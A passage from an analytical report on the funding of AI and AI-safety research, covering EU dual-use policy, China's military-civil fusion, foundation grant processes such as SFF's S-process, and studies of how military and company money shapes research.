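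The best-known opponent is René Repasi, a German Social Democrat responsible for part of the legislation in Parliament. He expects dual-use projects to bring confidentiality rules, limits on researchers from outside the EU and more paperwork. In Science|Business' *Plan to fund defence-linked research risks damaging openness, academic autonomy and simplification*, he asked whether a larger budget is "such a great gift" if it restricts how researchers work. There is also disagreement within the European People's Party, the group Lakos belongs to. Christian Ehler, a fellow member and Parliament's lead negotiator on the main regulation, told Science|Business that he was "relatively sceptical" about merging civil and military research.

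National ministers were more favourable to dual-use projects and supported them, with safeguards, in a debate on 30 September 2025, Agence Europe reported. Lithuania's minister wanted simpler procedures first. Austria's minister, Eva-Maria Holzleitner, asked for caution and more research on preventing conflict and building peace.

Two weeks before she spoke to the other ministers, Holzleitner had said that she wanted a coalition of countries to focus EU funding on "peace-related research". Science|Business took this as a euphemism for dual-use projects, but her words to the ministers suggest that she meant research about peace. Anyone relying only on the earlier article would probably have wrongly counted Austria as a supporter of dual-use funding.

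### The exception already made

The EU moved to loosen the rule before 2028. In April 2025 the Commission proposed a "mini-omnibus", a single law amending several current programmes to encourage defence investment. For Horizon Europe, it proposed letting the EIC support companies whose technology might have both civilian and military uses, and buy shares in defence companies that were ready to grow. Negotiators for Parliament and the member states reached a deal on 5 November, and the EPP Group welcomed it in *EU unlocks defence innovation* (2025) as opening existing research programmes to such technologies. Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 December.

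By June 2026 the EU had opened a €100 million call for defence companies, according to EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 100m defence scale up call* (2026). The exception began with companies and investment, where commercial aims were already normal. Repasi's objections concern university research, which is the harder case.

### Where the negotiations stand

EU member states agreed a partial position on the 2028 programme on 26 June 2026. The position, set out in the Council of the EU's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026), would make "dual-use by design" a general principle of the programme. Some calls for proposals would be reserved for dual-use technologies, and dual-use projects could also compete in open calls. The principle doesn't fix how much money the reserved calls would get, but any money taken from a fixed budget would leave less for purely civilian projects.

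Under this text, independent experts would still evaluate proposals, and the European Research Council, which funds basic research, would still select on excellence alone. Most of the change would therefore happen when officials write the calls, before the experts see a proposal. In an open call, a dual-use project and a civilian one could get equal scores for quality, and the experts would have no guidance on which aim to prefer.

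The text partly supports Repasi's fears. Applicants from outside the EU would be eligible for defence-related work at the EIC only if their country takes part in the defence section of the Competitiveness Fund, and companies would have to meet that fund's rules on foreign control. These limits would not apply to every dual-use project, so they don't show that ordinary university research would become closed.

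The member states cite economic growth as well as security. They note that the EU still spends less than its target of 3 percent of GDP on research, and they want the EIC to back companies too risky for banks and ordinary investors. Both reasons can justify funding the same company, such as a start-up that sells drone software to farmers and is looking for a military customer.

The Commission had proposed a "DARPA-like" approach at the EIC for defence and dual-use start-ups. In Parliament, Ehler's *Draft report on the proposal for a regulation* (2026) replaced this with an "ARPA-like" approach, in which programme managers would have more freedom to take risks, and deleted the reference to defence. Ehler also kept the word "defence" out of the title of one part of the programme, explaining that the Competitiveness Fund would pay for defence research.

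Ehler attributed the deletion of the reference to a recommendation by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, that the EIC should become an ARPA-type agency with more independent managers. Together with Ehler's doubts about mixing civil and military work, the deletion suggests that he wanted to keep the two apart, though this is an inference. Separation wouldn't necessarily mean less military research. A draft parliamentary report on the Competitiveness Fund proposed a "European DARPA" for the defence programme, Agence Europe reported.

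Parliament's research committee adopted its position on the Horizon Europe regulation on 10 November 2026, by 67 votes to 1 with 18 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026). The committee asked for €200 billion instead of the Commission's €175 billion, and for a council of at least 30 independent experts to advise on priorities and help draft calls. If the council survives the negotiations, scientists and companies would have more influence over setting the programme's aims. Ehler's draft may differ from the committee's final text on other points, since he had asked for a larger budget than the committee adopted.

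The vote came later than planned. In March, ERA Portal Austria's *ITRE Committee presents draft reports on FP10 proposal* (2026) gave September or October as the expected time for votes in both the committee and the full Parliament. The committee's mandate still needed the full Parliament's approval, and the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Plenary round-up* (2026) for late November mentions a debate on the EU's long-term budget but no vote on Horizon Europe. Talks can begin only when the member states also have a full mandate, including overall funding levels. Until the new law is in force, the civilian-only rule still applies, with exceptions for the EIC.

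### What outsiders know about selection in China

China's government has said openly that it wants to combine civilian and military research. In 2015, Xi Jinping made a national strategy of military-civil fusion, the policy of sharing technology, people and facilities between the two sectors. The State Council, China's cabinet, included fusion among the main tasks of its 2017 AI plan. The plan also called for systems to evaluate and supervise AI safety, so a Chinese agency can cite national strategy for either fusion or safety work.

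Much less is known about how Chinese officials choose between projects. The National Natural Science Foundation of China uses peer review for basic research, as NSF does. Outsiders studying military projects rely mostly on published purchasing notices. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou of CSET examined 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes still led, but newer private companies and civilian universities also won contracts.

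The notices are evidence that the Chinese military buys from civilian suppliers. They don't show that the policy caused each sale, because an army might buy good software from a private company without such a policy, as the Pentagon does. They also don't show which projects lost or how officials weighed cost, quality and political connections.

Analysts disagree about how far China's policy of military-civil fusion reaches. American officials have often said that the policy gives the Chinese military access to almost any civilian technology it wants. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), argued that this treats a goal as if it had already been achieved, and that China started the policy partly because its military and civilian sectors worked together so poorly. The contract records are consistent with a middle position, that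 the barriers between the sectors have fallen but not disappeared. The policy on paper would justify other governments in funding a much larger military programme in response than the contracts do.

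## How foundations choose what to fund

A foundation doesn't need a legislature's approval, so a few people can decide where its money goes. Foundations that fund AI safety often compare problems by importance (how much good solving the problem would do), tractability (how much progress extra effort would bring) and neglectedness (how little others already spend on it).

Multiplying the three factors gives the value of an extra grant. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each percent of a problem solved is worth 10 points, the world spends $10 million a year on the problem, and each 1 percent increase in spending solves another 0.05 percent of it. A new grant of $1 million raises spending by 10 percent and solves 0.5 percent of the problem, which is worth 5 points. If the world already spent $100 million a year, the same grant would be worth half a point.

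Manifund expects foundations to triple their giving to AI safety between 2025 and 2026. If foundations were the only funders, this would cut the value of an extra dollar to about a third, unless the danger had grown or there were more good projects to pay for. Neglect can also mislead a funder, since others may be avoiding a problem because it is hopeless.

An extra dollar can be worth much more or less than the average dollar already spent. A research group might have done excellent work with its first $1 million but need a second only to rent a larger office. A weaker group that can't afford its first engineer may then be the better choice. *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross Cause Fund*, from a research organisation that compares charitable causes, warns that budgets based on average or past results go out of date as the value of extra money changes. A grantmaker therefore has to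 estimate both how good a project is and how quickly its returns fall as funding grows.

### Who searches and who decides

Coefficient Giving's staff find most of its projects through their own research. Manifund counts 119 people at Coefficient who work on grants, 43 of them on its AI teams. Coefficient also issues requests for proposals. Its Project Tailwind, which opened in September 2026, lists safety projects that Coefficient would like to see and invites founders to start them, with $200,000 to more than $200 million available depending on the stage.

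In regranting, a funder gives a budget to outsiders, who make grants on their own judgement. Manifund's regrantors can get money to a project within days. This suits small, urgent projects that a large foundation might never hear about, but it relies heavily on one person being right.

Donor advisers such as Longview Philanthropy recommend grants, and the wealthy people they advise make the final decision. Longview offers to design an individual giving strategy for anyone who gives at least $1 million a year. Coefficient is expanding a similar practice. An adviser can bring in donors who would never build their own foundation, but a donor without expertise may approve whatever the adviser suggests.

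### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses a more formal method called the S-process (the "S" stands for simulation). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and SFF's main donor, helped design it. The steps below come from SFF's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*, its 2023 grant announcement and its rules for 2026.

1. An applicant requests a Speculation Grant, a quick grant from one of about 40 trusted individuals. Receiving one guarantees a place in the main round.
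2. The funders choose four to twelve part-time "recommenders".
3. For each application they assess, recommenders enter a curve showing how much good each further dollar would do.
4. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their curves.
5. The funders enter similar curves for the recommenders, which determine how much money each one directs.
6. The software takes a turn for each recommender in succession. On each turn it gives a small sum to the applicant for whom, by that recommender's curves, the next dollar would do the most good.
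7. The funders make final adjustments and decide whether to pay.

Suppose two recommenders, Ada and Ben, direct $300,000 each, with $100,000 given out per turn. (In one early round, it was $1,000 per turn.) The table shows how many points of good each expects from an applicant's first, second and third $100,000.

| | Interpretability lab | Training course | Policy group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
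| Ada | 9, 6, 3 | 5, 4, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Ben | 8, 5, 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 10, 7, 4 |

Ada first gives $100,000 to the lab (worth 9 points to her), and Ben gives $100,000 to the policy group (worth 10 to him). Ada then funds the lab again, because its second $100,000 is worth 6 to her and the course's first is worth 5. Ben values the lab's first $100,000 more than the policy group's second, but Ada has already provided it, so he funds the policy group again. On their last turns, Ada funds the course (5) and Ben funds the policy group (4).

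| Method | Lab | Course | Policy group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taking turns | $200,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Averaging the two sets of points | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |

The policy group gets the largest grant even though Ada considers it worthless. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) intends this result, and says the system generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone likes. This helps unusual ideas that a committee would reject.

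Taking turns also rewards dishonesty. If Ada claims that the lab is worth only 3, 3 and 1, her first two turns go to the course and Ben pays for the lab's first $100,000. Her last turn then goes to the lab, and his last turn goes to the policy group. Each applicant ends up with $200,000. By Ada's true values, this is worth 24 points, compared with 20 if she is honest.

Oliver Habryka, who also helped design the S-process, has started a platform with a different rule, which he describes in *Lightcone Commons* (2026). When two evaluators want to fund the same project, they share its cost in proportion to their budgets. Ada and Ben would each pay half of the lab's $200,000 and have $200,000 left for their other favourite, so Ada would gain nothing from her false claim. SFF's rounds rely more on the people involved to keep the process honest. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has taken part in four rounds,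 writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that SFF is unusually good at persuading recommenders not to game the system and at excluding those who try.

### How the S-process works in practice

SFF divides its recommenders into a Main Track and two smaller tracks, one for freedom and one for fairness. It also averages all the recommenders' curves to create an artificial recommender. This average is useful for supporting organisations that the individual tracks favour less strongly, such as FAR.AI. It accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR.AI, according to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

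Each track's budget is hard to predict because the funders decide late in the process whose judgement they trust most. In 2026 SFF expected the three recommenders on the Freedom Track to direct $2 million to $4 million, but Manifund reports that they directed $31.2 million, about half of the main round.

SFF can also show other donors where more money would go. For *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*, it reran the simulation with an extra $5 million. The quality of the results depends on how good the recommenders' curves are.

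Those curves can be wrong. *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), written by one of that year's recommenders, reports that another recommender's curves initially implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and changed only after a colleague objected. SFF told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work, but the writer needed much longer and thinks they read no application in full. SFF replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 of the roughly 200 proposals. Even so, 30 hours allows only 36 minutes for each of those, without counting meetings.

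The critic also objected to the five months between the deadline and the decisions. SFF answered that Speculation Grants exist for urgent cases and that its speculators had approved over $8 million in these grants in April and May.

Some of the weaknesses come from using temporary recommenders at all. According to *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* (2026), permanent staff can follow an organisation for years, make private grants and offer money on condition that a grantee changes its plans. A commenter added that a foundation can decide a project should exist and recruit people to do it, which is hard for someone hired for three months. SFF pointed out that three to six recommenders usually return each year and that its own staff keep knowledge from earlier rounds.

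Habryka defends competing evaluators on the grounds that they criticise each other in front of the donor. Foundation staff share a reputation, so they have a reason to present a united front. Both arguments are plausible, and a donor could use staff for large, long-term grants and competing evaluators for projects the staff have overlooked.

### Projects that might do harm

In 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) gave OpenAI $30 million. OpenAI was then a non-profit laboratory working on both capability and safety, and Open Philanthropy hoped that a partnership, including a seat on the board, would let it influence how OpenAI handled the risks of AI. The money was for general support, so it could also pay for capability research. It is hard to say whether the influence justified the grant, because nobody knows what OpenAI would have done without it.

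General support creates the same difficulty on a smaller scale today. Nearly all of SFF's 2025 recommendations were for general support, which lets a good organisation respond to events but leaves the choice of individual projects to the organisation rather than the funder. Schmidt Sciences avoids the problem of mixed aims by accepting both. Manifund describes its wider AI portfolio as focused more on beneficial uses and faster capabilities progress than on safety.

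The S-process is a poor filter for harmful projects because one enthusiastic recommender can be enough to get a project funded. If each of ten recommenders has an independent 10 percent chance of mistakenly loving a project that would do more harm than good, the chance that at least one of them does is 65 percent.

As a partial safeguard, Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs SFF's rounds, can refuse to handle a grant. SFC is most likely to do this when it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits, according to SFF's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026). In 2026 SFC asked nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. SFC judges each case individually, so applicants can't use this test to predict which capability research it would reject.

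SFC has been more specific about public advocacy. According to Manifund, SFC doesn't want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI, or to work with people who spread calls for violence. In October, SFF also withdrew a recommendation for one researcher over public statements. Lightcone Commons doesn't let funders or evaluators block each other's grants, because Habryka wants people with opposing views to be able to jointly fund projects they agree on. He can still decline to process a grant through the platform's own legal entities.

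Foundations also pay for work that serves national security. In 2019 Open Philanthropy committed $55 million to founding CSET, whose researchers later estimated the Chinese military's AI purchases. In 2025 SFF recommended about $1 million for a technology and security policy centre at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that often works for the US government. These grants fund policy research, so counting them as military funding would be misleading, but the results can help one state against another.

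The Survival and Flourishing Fund's eligibility rules favor the US side in that rivalry. The fund can't recommend money for charities in countries "considered adversarial to the US", and it normally limits company funding to the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. A company elsewhere may have to make stricter commitments to open-source development. The reason is American charity law, but openly releasing a dangerous capability could make the problem worse. The Astralis Foundation instead supports safety research and cooperation in Asia, including China.

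### Few donors, close ties and shares in AI companies

The procedures vary, but few people provide the money. Coefficient, which Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna mainly fund, provided almost three-quarters of the philanthropic total for 2025. In 2026 Moskovitz also provided $29.0 million of SFF's main round, and Tallinn provided the other $34.1 million. Both men joined the first round of Lightcone Commons. A researcher rejected by all three organisations has therefore often been rejected by people spending the same two fortunes.

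Defenders of the S-process can answer that it lets recommenders with different views spend one donor's money. SFF also tries to attract other donors. About 28 percent of what it recommended in 2025 was matching pledges, which it pays only if other donors contribute. Neither measure gives the public a say, and Tallinn and Moskovitz can still overrule any recommendation.

Grantmakers and grant recipients also tend to know each other. When Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that its executive director shared a house with two OpenAI researchers and was engaged to the sister of one of them. Disclosing such ties lets readers give a funding decision less weight, but the ties can still influence it.

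In the S-process, recommenders declare conflicts of interest and can't direct money to organisations where they have one, though other recommenders can. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was on the Main Track in 2025. The institute received a recommendation of $1.61 million, of which $1.56 million came from the Freedom Track. The conflict rule could explain this split, but so could a difference of opinion between the tracks.

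SFC's advisory panel raises a similar concern. Three of its four named members (FAR.AI, the Center for AI Safety and the Foundation for American Innovation) received SFF recommendations in 2025 and now advise on grants to others in their field. In a small field, the people who understand a proposal are often its author's colleagues or competitors. That justifies asking for their advice, but it's also a reason to include reviewers from outside the field.

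Payment can bias advice too. Lightcone Commons pays evaluators 2 percent of the money they direct, or up to $900,000 in total for a $45 million round, so an evaluator who advises a donor to wait earns nothing. Mowshowitz worries that taking part could itself distort evaluators' thinking, although he says this didn't happen to him at SFF.

Several major donors have also invested in the companies whose risks they pay people to study. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and the other investors included Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the foundation now called Macroscopic. Foundations that these investors run or finance supplied about 85 percent of the philanthropic total for 2025. Some of the investors may have since sold or donated their shares, and their financial interest doesn't show that any grant was biased.

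Coefficient has tried to reduce the problem. Manifund reports that in October 2026, Coefficient said that by default it and Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation would keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which has no role in AI policy. The rule doesn't cover what a donor owns personally. Astralis goes further and takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

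The OpenAI Foundation has the most direct conflict of interest, because it owns a large stake in OpenAI and one of the company's founders, Wojciech Zaremba, runs the foundation's AI resilience programme. Research could raise the value of that stake by making OpenAI's products more reliable, or lower it by leading to strict limits on the company. The foundation can reply that the stake pays for the grants and that much of the programme, such as work on biological threats, poses little danger to OpenAI's profits. It has not named its grantees, so outsiders cannot yet check for bias by seeing whether it funds the company's critics. It also has no application process for safety researchers.

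### Checking past choices

Few people have tested whether foundations choose well. In 2021 the researcher Nuño Sempere checked the results of grants the Long-Term Future Fund made in 2018 and 2019, relying mainly on public information. He judged that most of the projects he could assess had gone at least as well as expected. That is mildly encouraging, but one person's expectations are a loose standard, and he did not compare grantees with rejected applicants.

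The 2026 recommender who criticised SFF still guessed that its choices achieve more than half the value a better system could get from the same budget. This is an informed opinion from before the year's grants were final, not a measurement of results. Grantmaking.ai, a new programme that funded 33 of 581 applicants, published a retrospective within weeks of its first round, too soon for the research to have produced much.

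Some funders reward success after the fact instead of trying to predict it. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that accept correction, had awarded $75,000 in prizes for existing work by the end of September 2026. Lightcone Commons encourages donors to give larger budgets to people whose quick grants later impress its evaluators. Both methods reward good judgement, although the evaluators may share the blind spots of the people they judge.

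SFF already has the data for a better test. Its recommenders' curves record how much good they expected from each application they assessed, including those that narrowly missed out. Researchers could spend several years following the applicants who narrowly won or narrowly missed funding, and ask reviewers who don't know which applicants were funded to rate their work. If the two groups did equally well, either the money made little difference or the unfunded applicants had found money elsewhere, so the study would also need to record their other funding.

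## What military and company money does to research

Comparing applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it can also show how military money affects research, and economists have done this for one US Air Force programme. Most of the other evidence comes from reading funders' calls for proposals or counting citations. Those methods can show that military-funded or company-funded research differs from other research, but not that the money caused the difference.

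### Dependence and patience

Critics of military money say it draws researchers towards weapons and makes universities dependent. Margaret O'Mara, a historian at the University of Washington, told Inside Higher Ed in early 2024 that the US government's spending "essentially makes universities agents of the state". *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) reports that Carnegie Mellon University, a leading centre of AI research, got 42 percent of its research funding from the Department of Defense. In 2020 three other universities received more than half of the roughly $2.5 billion that the department gave to university science and engineering. A university that relies heavily on one department would find it hard to turn down the next contract, whatever its staff thought of the work. These figures cover all fields, so they don't show how much AI research depends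 on the military.

Emelia Probasco of CSET, a former naval officer who advised a Pentagon innovation unit, told Inside Higher Ed that critics overlook the Defense Department's spending on health and business research. Other defenders argue that the military pays for slow, uncertain work that others neglect. The best-known example in AI is the neural network research of Geoffrey Hinton, David Rumelhart and James McClelland in the 1980s. Pyati writes in *How Universities Shaped Artificial Intelligence to Support National Defense* that the three researchers had no military application in mind and could not have made their discoveries without sustained support from the Defense Department, the National Institutes of Health and NSF.

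The example shows that defence money can support research driven by curiosity, but two civilian agencies also paid for the work, so it may not have needed a military funder. Pyati writes for the Association of American Universities, whose members receive this money. The article is about successes, and a fair test would also include the long-term projects that led nowhere.

Both sides could be right about different periods. DARPA gave early AI researchers years of freedom before it asked for military applications. A study of language-processing research, which Widder and colleagues cite, found that the field changed course when the Department of Defense moved from patient funding to benchmarks (shared tests that score each system).

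### What defence solicitations ask for

Widder and colleagues studied how the US Department of Defense describes the research it wants. They started with 46,175 solicitations from the US government's grants website, narrowed them to the 9,292 from the department, and then kept only the PDF files. That left 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023.

The researchers could not read all of these closely, so they used software to build a searchable database, group yearly editions of the same call by their nearly identical titles, and sort passages into 40 topics by vocabulary. They then chose documents to read in full, including three recurring programmes labelled as basic research and a selection from 101 results of a search for "AI" among DARPA's calls.

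Calls for basic research often mentioned the battlefield. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship asked for ambitious "blue sky" research, but suggested that work on neural activity could lead to devices connecting soldiers' brains with AI agents. In a call for research on laser sensing, the Army said the results could help aim artillery. Another call, for an "Internet of Battlefield Things", offered basic research money for the core work and a route to applied funding afterwards.

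For a researcher deciding whether to apply, the label "basic" is therefore a poor guide to what the funder hopes to do with the results. Widder and colleagues go further, arguing that the label lets researchers avoid the moral question of military use, and that they learn to describe their problems in military terms as they compete for grants.

Solicitations can't establish the second part of that argument, because an applicant might add a paragraph about artillery to a proposal and then do the research they had already planned. Widder and colleagues did not study which projects won funding, and they describe their analysis as indicative. They also don't report how many basic research calls named a battlefield use, so readers can't tell how typical the examples are.

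The clearest sign of military steering is the change in the fellowship's neuroscience topic. In 2016 it covered soldiers' resilience to lack of sleep, and brain-machine devices to help people recover from brain injuries. In later years it was mostly about using neuroscience to inspire new AI, and the devices were meant to link soldiers with AI systems. This gave neuroscientists who wanted the fellowship a reason to move towards AI, though the calls don't show how many did.

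Universities also influenced the military. The Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative, which gave 31 teams a total of $220 million in 2023, tended to name new techniques shortly after they became popular among academics. In 2017 and 2018, when deep learning (the training of large neural networks) was already popular, defence funders complained of its "crippling fragility" in their calls for proposals, and several calls excluded it altogether. The rest of the field kept working on it, and by about 2020 defence funders were writing about it enthusiastically.

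This episode is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the critics' claim, that the military sets the direction of AI research. It doesn't clearly support the defenders' view either, because excluding deep learning might have sustained research on less fashionable methods but might also have delayed useful work on making neural networks reliable.

Military and safety aims overlap most often on reliability in these calls. In many of them, the military funder praises a method, then asks for research on the one problem that prevents its use in the field. According to a 2020 call, tiny disturbances could easily defeat deep learning, the same fault that GARD addressed. A funder of safety research could share the cost of such a project with a defence agency if it accepted that the agency wanted to improve a weapon or surveillance system.

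### Papers that companies fund

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) is the largest recent study of company funding in AI. Gnewuch and Ruas used the bibliographic database Scopus to examine 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, mainly from 2018 to 2022. They identified funders from the acknowledgements and counted any funder that was neither public nor non-profit as a company. The title is a little misleading, because the 3,136 company names on their list are not all large technology firms.

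| | Funded by a company | Other funding | No funding recorded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Papers | 4,801 | 25,190 | 19,820 |
| Median citations | 86 | 44 | 10 |
| Mean citations | 304 | 171 | 49 |
| Citations going to the ten most-cited fields | 77% | 75% | 72% |

The typical company-funded paper received about twice as many citations as the typical paper with public or non-profit money. The gap looks wider in the study's best-known result, where 12 percent of company-funded papers had high impact, compared with 4 percent of those with other funding and 2 percent of the rest.

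Those percentages match each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. The h5-index is the largest number *h* for which *h* papers from the five years have at least *h* citations each. Dividing it by the number of papers puts large groups at a disadvantage. For example, a group with 100 papers and an index of 10 gets 10 percent. If it gained 300 more papers with the same pattern of citations, its index might rise only to 20, which gives 5 percent. The group with other funding is more than five times the size of the company-funded group, so the medians are a safer comparison.

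Company money may not have caused even the twofold difference. Companies can choose strong research groups and popular topics, and some of the papers they fund introduce software that thousands of others use and cite. Gnewuch and Ruas found a correlation of 0.133 between type of funding and citations. The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, so it is less than 2 percent, not 13.3 percent as they interpret it.

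Studies of who wrote the papers, rather than who paid for them, have reached different conclusions. Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, found that papers with a company author received significantly more citations. Among the earlier studies they review, one of 15,000 articles from 2004 to 2016 found no significant advantage for company papers. Another, of about 90,000 preprints, found an advantage that remained after accounting for year, topic and the number of institutions involved. A third found that AI researchers whose work had more impact were more likely to move into industry, so some of the advantage probably comes from the people companies attract rather than from the money.

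The evidence that company-funded research is insular is weaker than the title of Gnewuch and Ruas's paper suggests. Company-funded papers cited other company-funded papers 2 percentage points more than average, but papers with other funding, and papers with none, cited their own kind above average by an even wider margin. Company-funded papers also cited work that was about seven weeks newer, on average, than the work cited by papers with public or non-profit funding, but neither difference would justify refusing a company's money.

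The study is a limited guide for present decisions because it ends in 2022 and leaves out NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, which the database didn't cover. Acknowledgements are also an incomplete record of company support, which often takes the form of computing time or access to models. A paper by a company's own staff may acknowledge no grant and so count as unfunded.

### Influence through selection

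*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company can shift a field towards questions it likes without changing anyone's results. The company funds researchers who already ask those questions and doesn't interfere with their work. These researchers publish more, win promotion and train more students, so their questions take up more of the field.

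A hypothetical example shows how large such an effect could be. Suppose 50 researchers study how a product's design causes harm, 50 study how its users cause harm, and each writes one paper a year. A company then gives grants to 30 of the researchers studying users, who each begin writing two papers a year. Papers about users rise from 50 to 62 percent of the total, although nobody has changed their topic or views. A study comparing each researcher's work before and after the grants would find no influence on what they studied.

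The closest evidence comes from research on social media. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. About 49 percent had an author with a recent tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft through employment, funding or collaboration. These ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation but unusually rare in research on platform dynamics. Studies of mental health, political behaviour and social networks showed no such imbalance.

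That pattern fits the selection argument, but it has other explanations. Researchers critical of platform design may avoid companies, or companies may have the data that misinformation researchers need. The groups of papers were also small, from 31 to 82 each. There is clearer evidence that support was concentrated, since a tenth of the authors accounted for 79 percent of all the years of company funding and collaboration. So a company that wanted to influence the field would need to choose only a few people.

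Companies can also affect results through study design. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) compare the standards of proof in research involving Meta. One internal study used a lenient threshold (p below 0.1) for benefits to well-being. Studies of possible political effects, which Meta ran with outside academics, used stricter corrections. Under those corrections, a reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who had left the platform was not significant, though it would have passed the lenient threshold. Correcting for many tests is good practice, so the objection is to the inconsistency.

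Something similar could happen in AI safety. A company might prefer to fund research on criminals who misuse its models rather than on faults in how it trains them. Both subjects deserve study, so the preference would be hard to criticise in any single grant. Gnewuch and Ruas could not have detected it because they sorted citations only into broad fields such as linguistics. Among the AI studies that Färber and Tampakis review, the nearest to a test of this covered 10,000 machine learning papers. It found no significant difference between company and academic papers in their use of terms about social impact. Counting words is a rough method, but the result is a reason not to assume that AI research has the same bias as social media research.

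AI researchers also have an advantage over social media researchers, because anyone can download and examine an open-weight model, while only a platform can run an experiment on all its users. But researchers who need to study how the most advanced closed models are trained depend on the companies that make them, much as social media researchers depend on Meta for its data.

### Whether defence research displaces private research

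Government research money might replace what companies would have spent, or make scarce scientists more expensive to hire, so that companies do less research. Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, tested this with data on industries in OECD countries and individual French firms.

Governments may put more money into industries that are already growing, so a simple comparison would mislead. The economists therefore used changes in defence research funding that they could predict from national military budgets. Suppose aerospace usually receives 40 percent of a country's defence research money. If a foreign threat leads the government to add $1 billion, the predicted increase for aerospace is $400 million, whether or not the industry has promising ideas that year. Any later rise in private research is then more likely to result from the public money.

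Moretti and colleagues found that, on average, a 10 percent increase in government-funded research led to a 5 to 6 percent increase in privately funded research. In an industry with $100 million of public money and $400 million of private money, an extra $10 million from the government would lead companies to spend another $20 million to $24 million. They also found that private research rose in the same industry in other countries, and that the additional research increased productivity.

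This is good evidence that defence research does not generally displace private research. It is less useful for choosing between a military and a civilian programme, because it measures the effect of more public research. The same spending by a civilian agency might have had a larger or smaller effect.

The percentages also don't apply directly to AI, where private spending is so much larger than public spending. US agencies estimated their core AI research at about $2.4 billion for fiscal 2025, so a 10 percent increase would be $240 million. If companies spent $100 billion a year on AI research, a 5 to 6 percent increase would be $5 billion to $6 billion, more than 20 times the increase in public money that would have to cause it. That is implausible when companies already have strong commercial reasons to invest. An effect on a smaller part of the field, such as robust image recognition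 for vehicles, is more plausible.

### Open and specified Air Force awards

The Air Force comparison is about how tightly a military funder should define what it wants. In the US government's programme of research awards for small businesses, the Air Force traditionally invited proposals on very specific topics, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

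Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Opening up Military Innovation*. Three evaluators scored each proposal, and a proposal won if it scored above a cutoff set by the available budget. Companies just above and just below the cutoff should have been similar, so later differences between them are probably effects of winning. The main sample had 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award. The table shows the percentage-point change that winning made to a company's chance of each outcome by early 2023.

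| Later outcome | Open award | Specified award |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A defence contract outside the small-business programme | +11.4 | No clear effect |
| Venture capital investment | About +12 | No clear effect |
| A patent | +8.9 | No increase |
| A patent drawing on an unusually wide range of technologies | +7.0 | No clear effect |
| Further small-business awards | No clear effect | An increase, on weak evidence |

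The open awards achieved this with less money, about $50,000 each compared with $150,000 for the specified awards. Winning a specified award mainly seemed to help companies win more awards from the same programme. This form of dependence came from how the military chose projects as well as from the money itself.

Open competitions also attracted different companies, which could have explained the results. To check, Howell and colleagues looked at 507 companies that had applied for specified topics before entering an open competition. Winning an open award still raised their chance of a defence contract by 15.1 percentage points. Within the traditional programme, less specific topics produced more patents than very specific ones. Both results suggest that the freedom to propose an idea had an effect beyond the difference in companies.

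Some caution is warranted because the estimate for defence contracts has a wide margin of error, one of the researchers worked for the Air Force, and another was an unpaid government employee for the purposes of the study. The study also compares two kinds of military award, so it can't show what the same companies would have done with civilian money. An earlier study by Howell found that small-business awards from the civilian Department of Energy had positive effects. That department's topics were broader than the Air Force's specified ones, which again suggests that the breadth of the call matters.

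The Air Force counts a later defence contract as success, but someone worried about repurposing could take the same 11.4 points as evidence that a small award with few restrictions is an effective way to bring civilian technology into military use. An open award lets the company choose its method but still requires it to look for a military customer.

The findings probably apply to AI start-ups. Among companies outside aerospace and defence, winning an open award raised the chance of a defence contract by 16.4 percentage points, compared with 9.4 points for all companies in the same larger sample. Much AI software similarly has a civilian market before a military one. The findings are less relevant to university research, because few academics seek venture capital or procurement contracts, and patents are a poor measure of work on interpretability or the theory of learning. The study also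 did not measure safety.

### Telling distortion from patience

Researchers could check whether military money distorts AI research or pays for neglected work, because the two claims lead to different predictions.

| Observation | If the money distorts research | If it pays for neglected work |
| --- | --- | --- |
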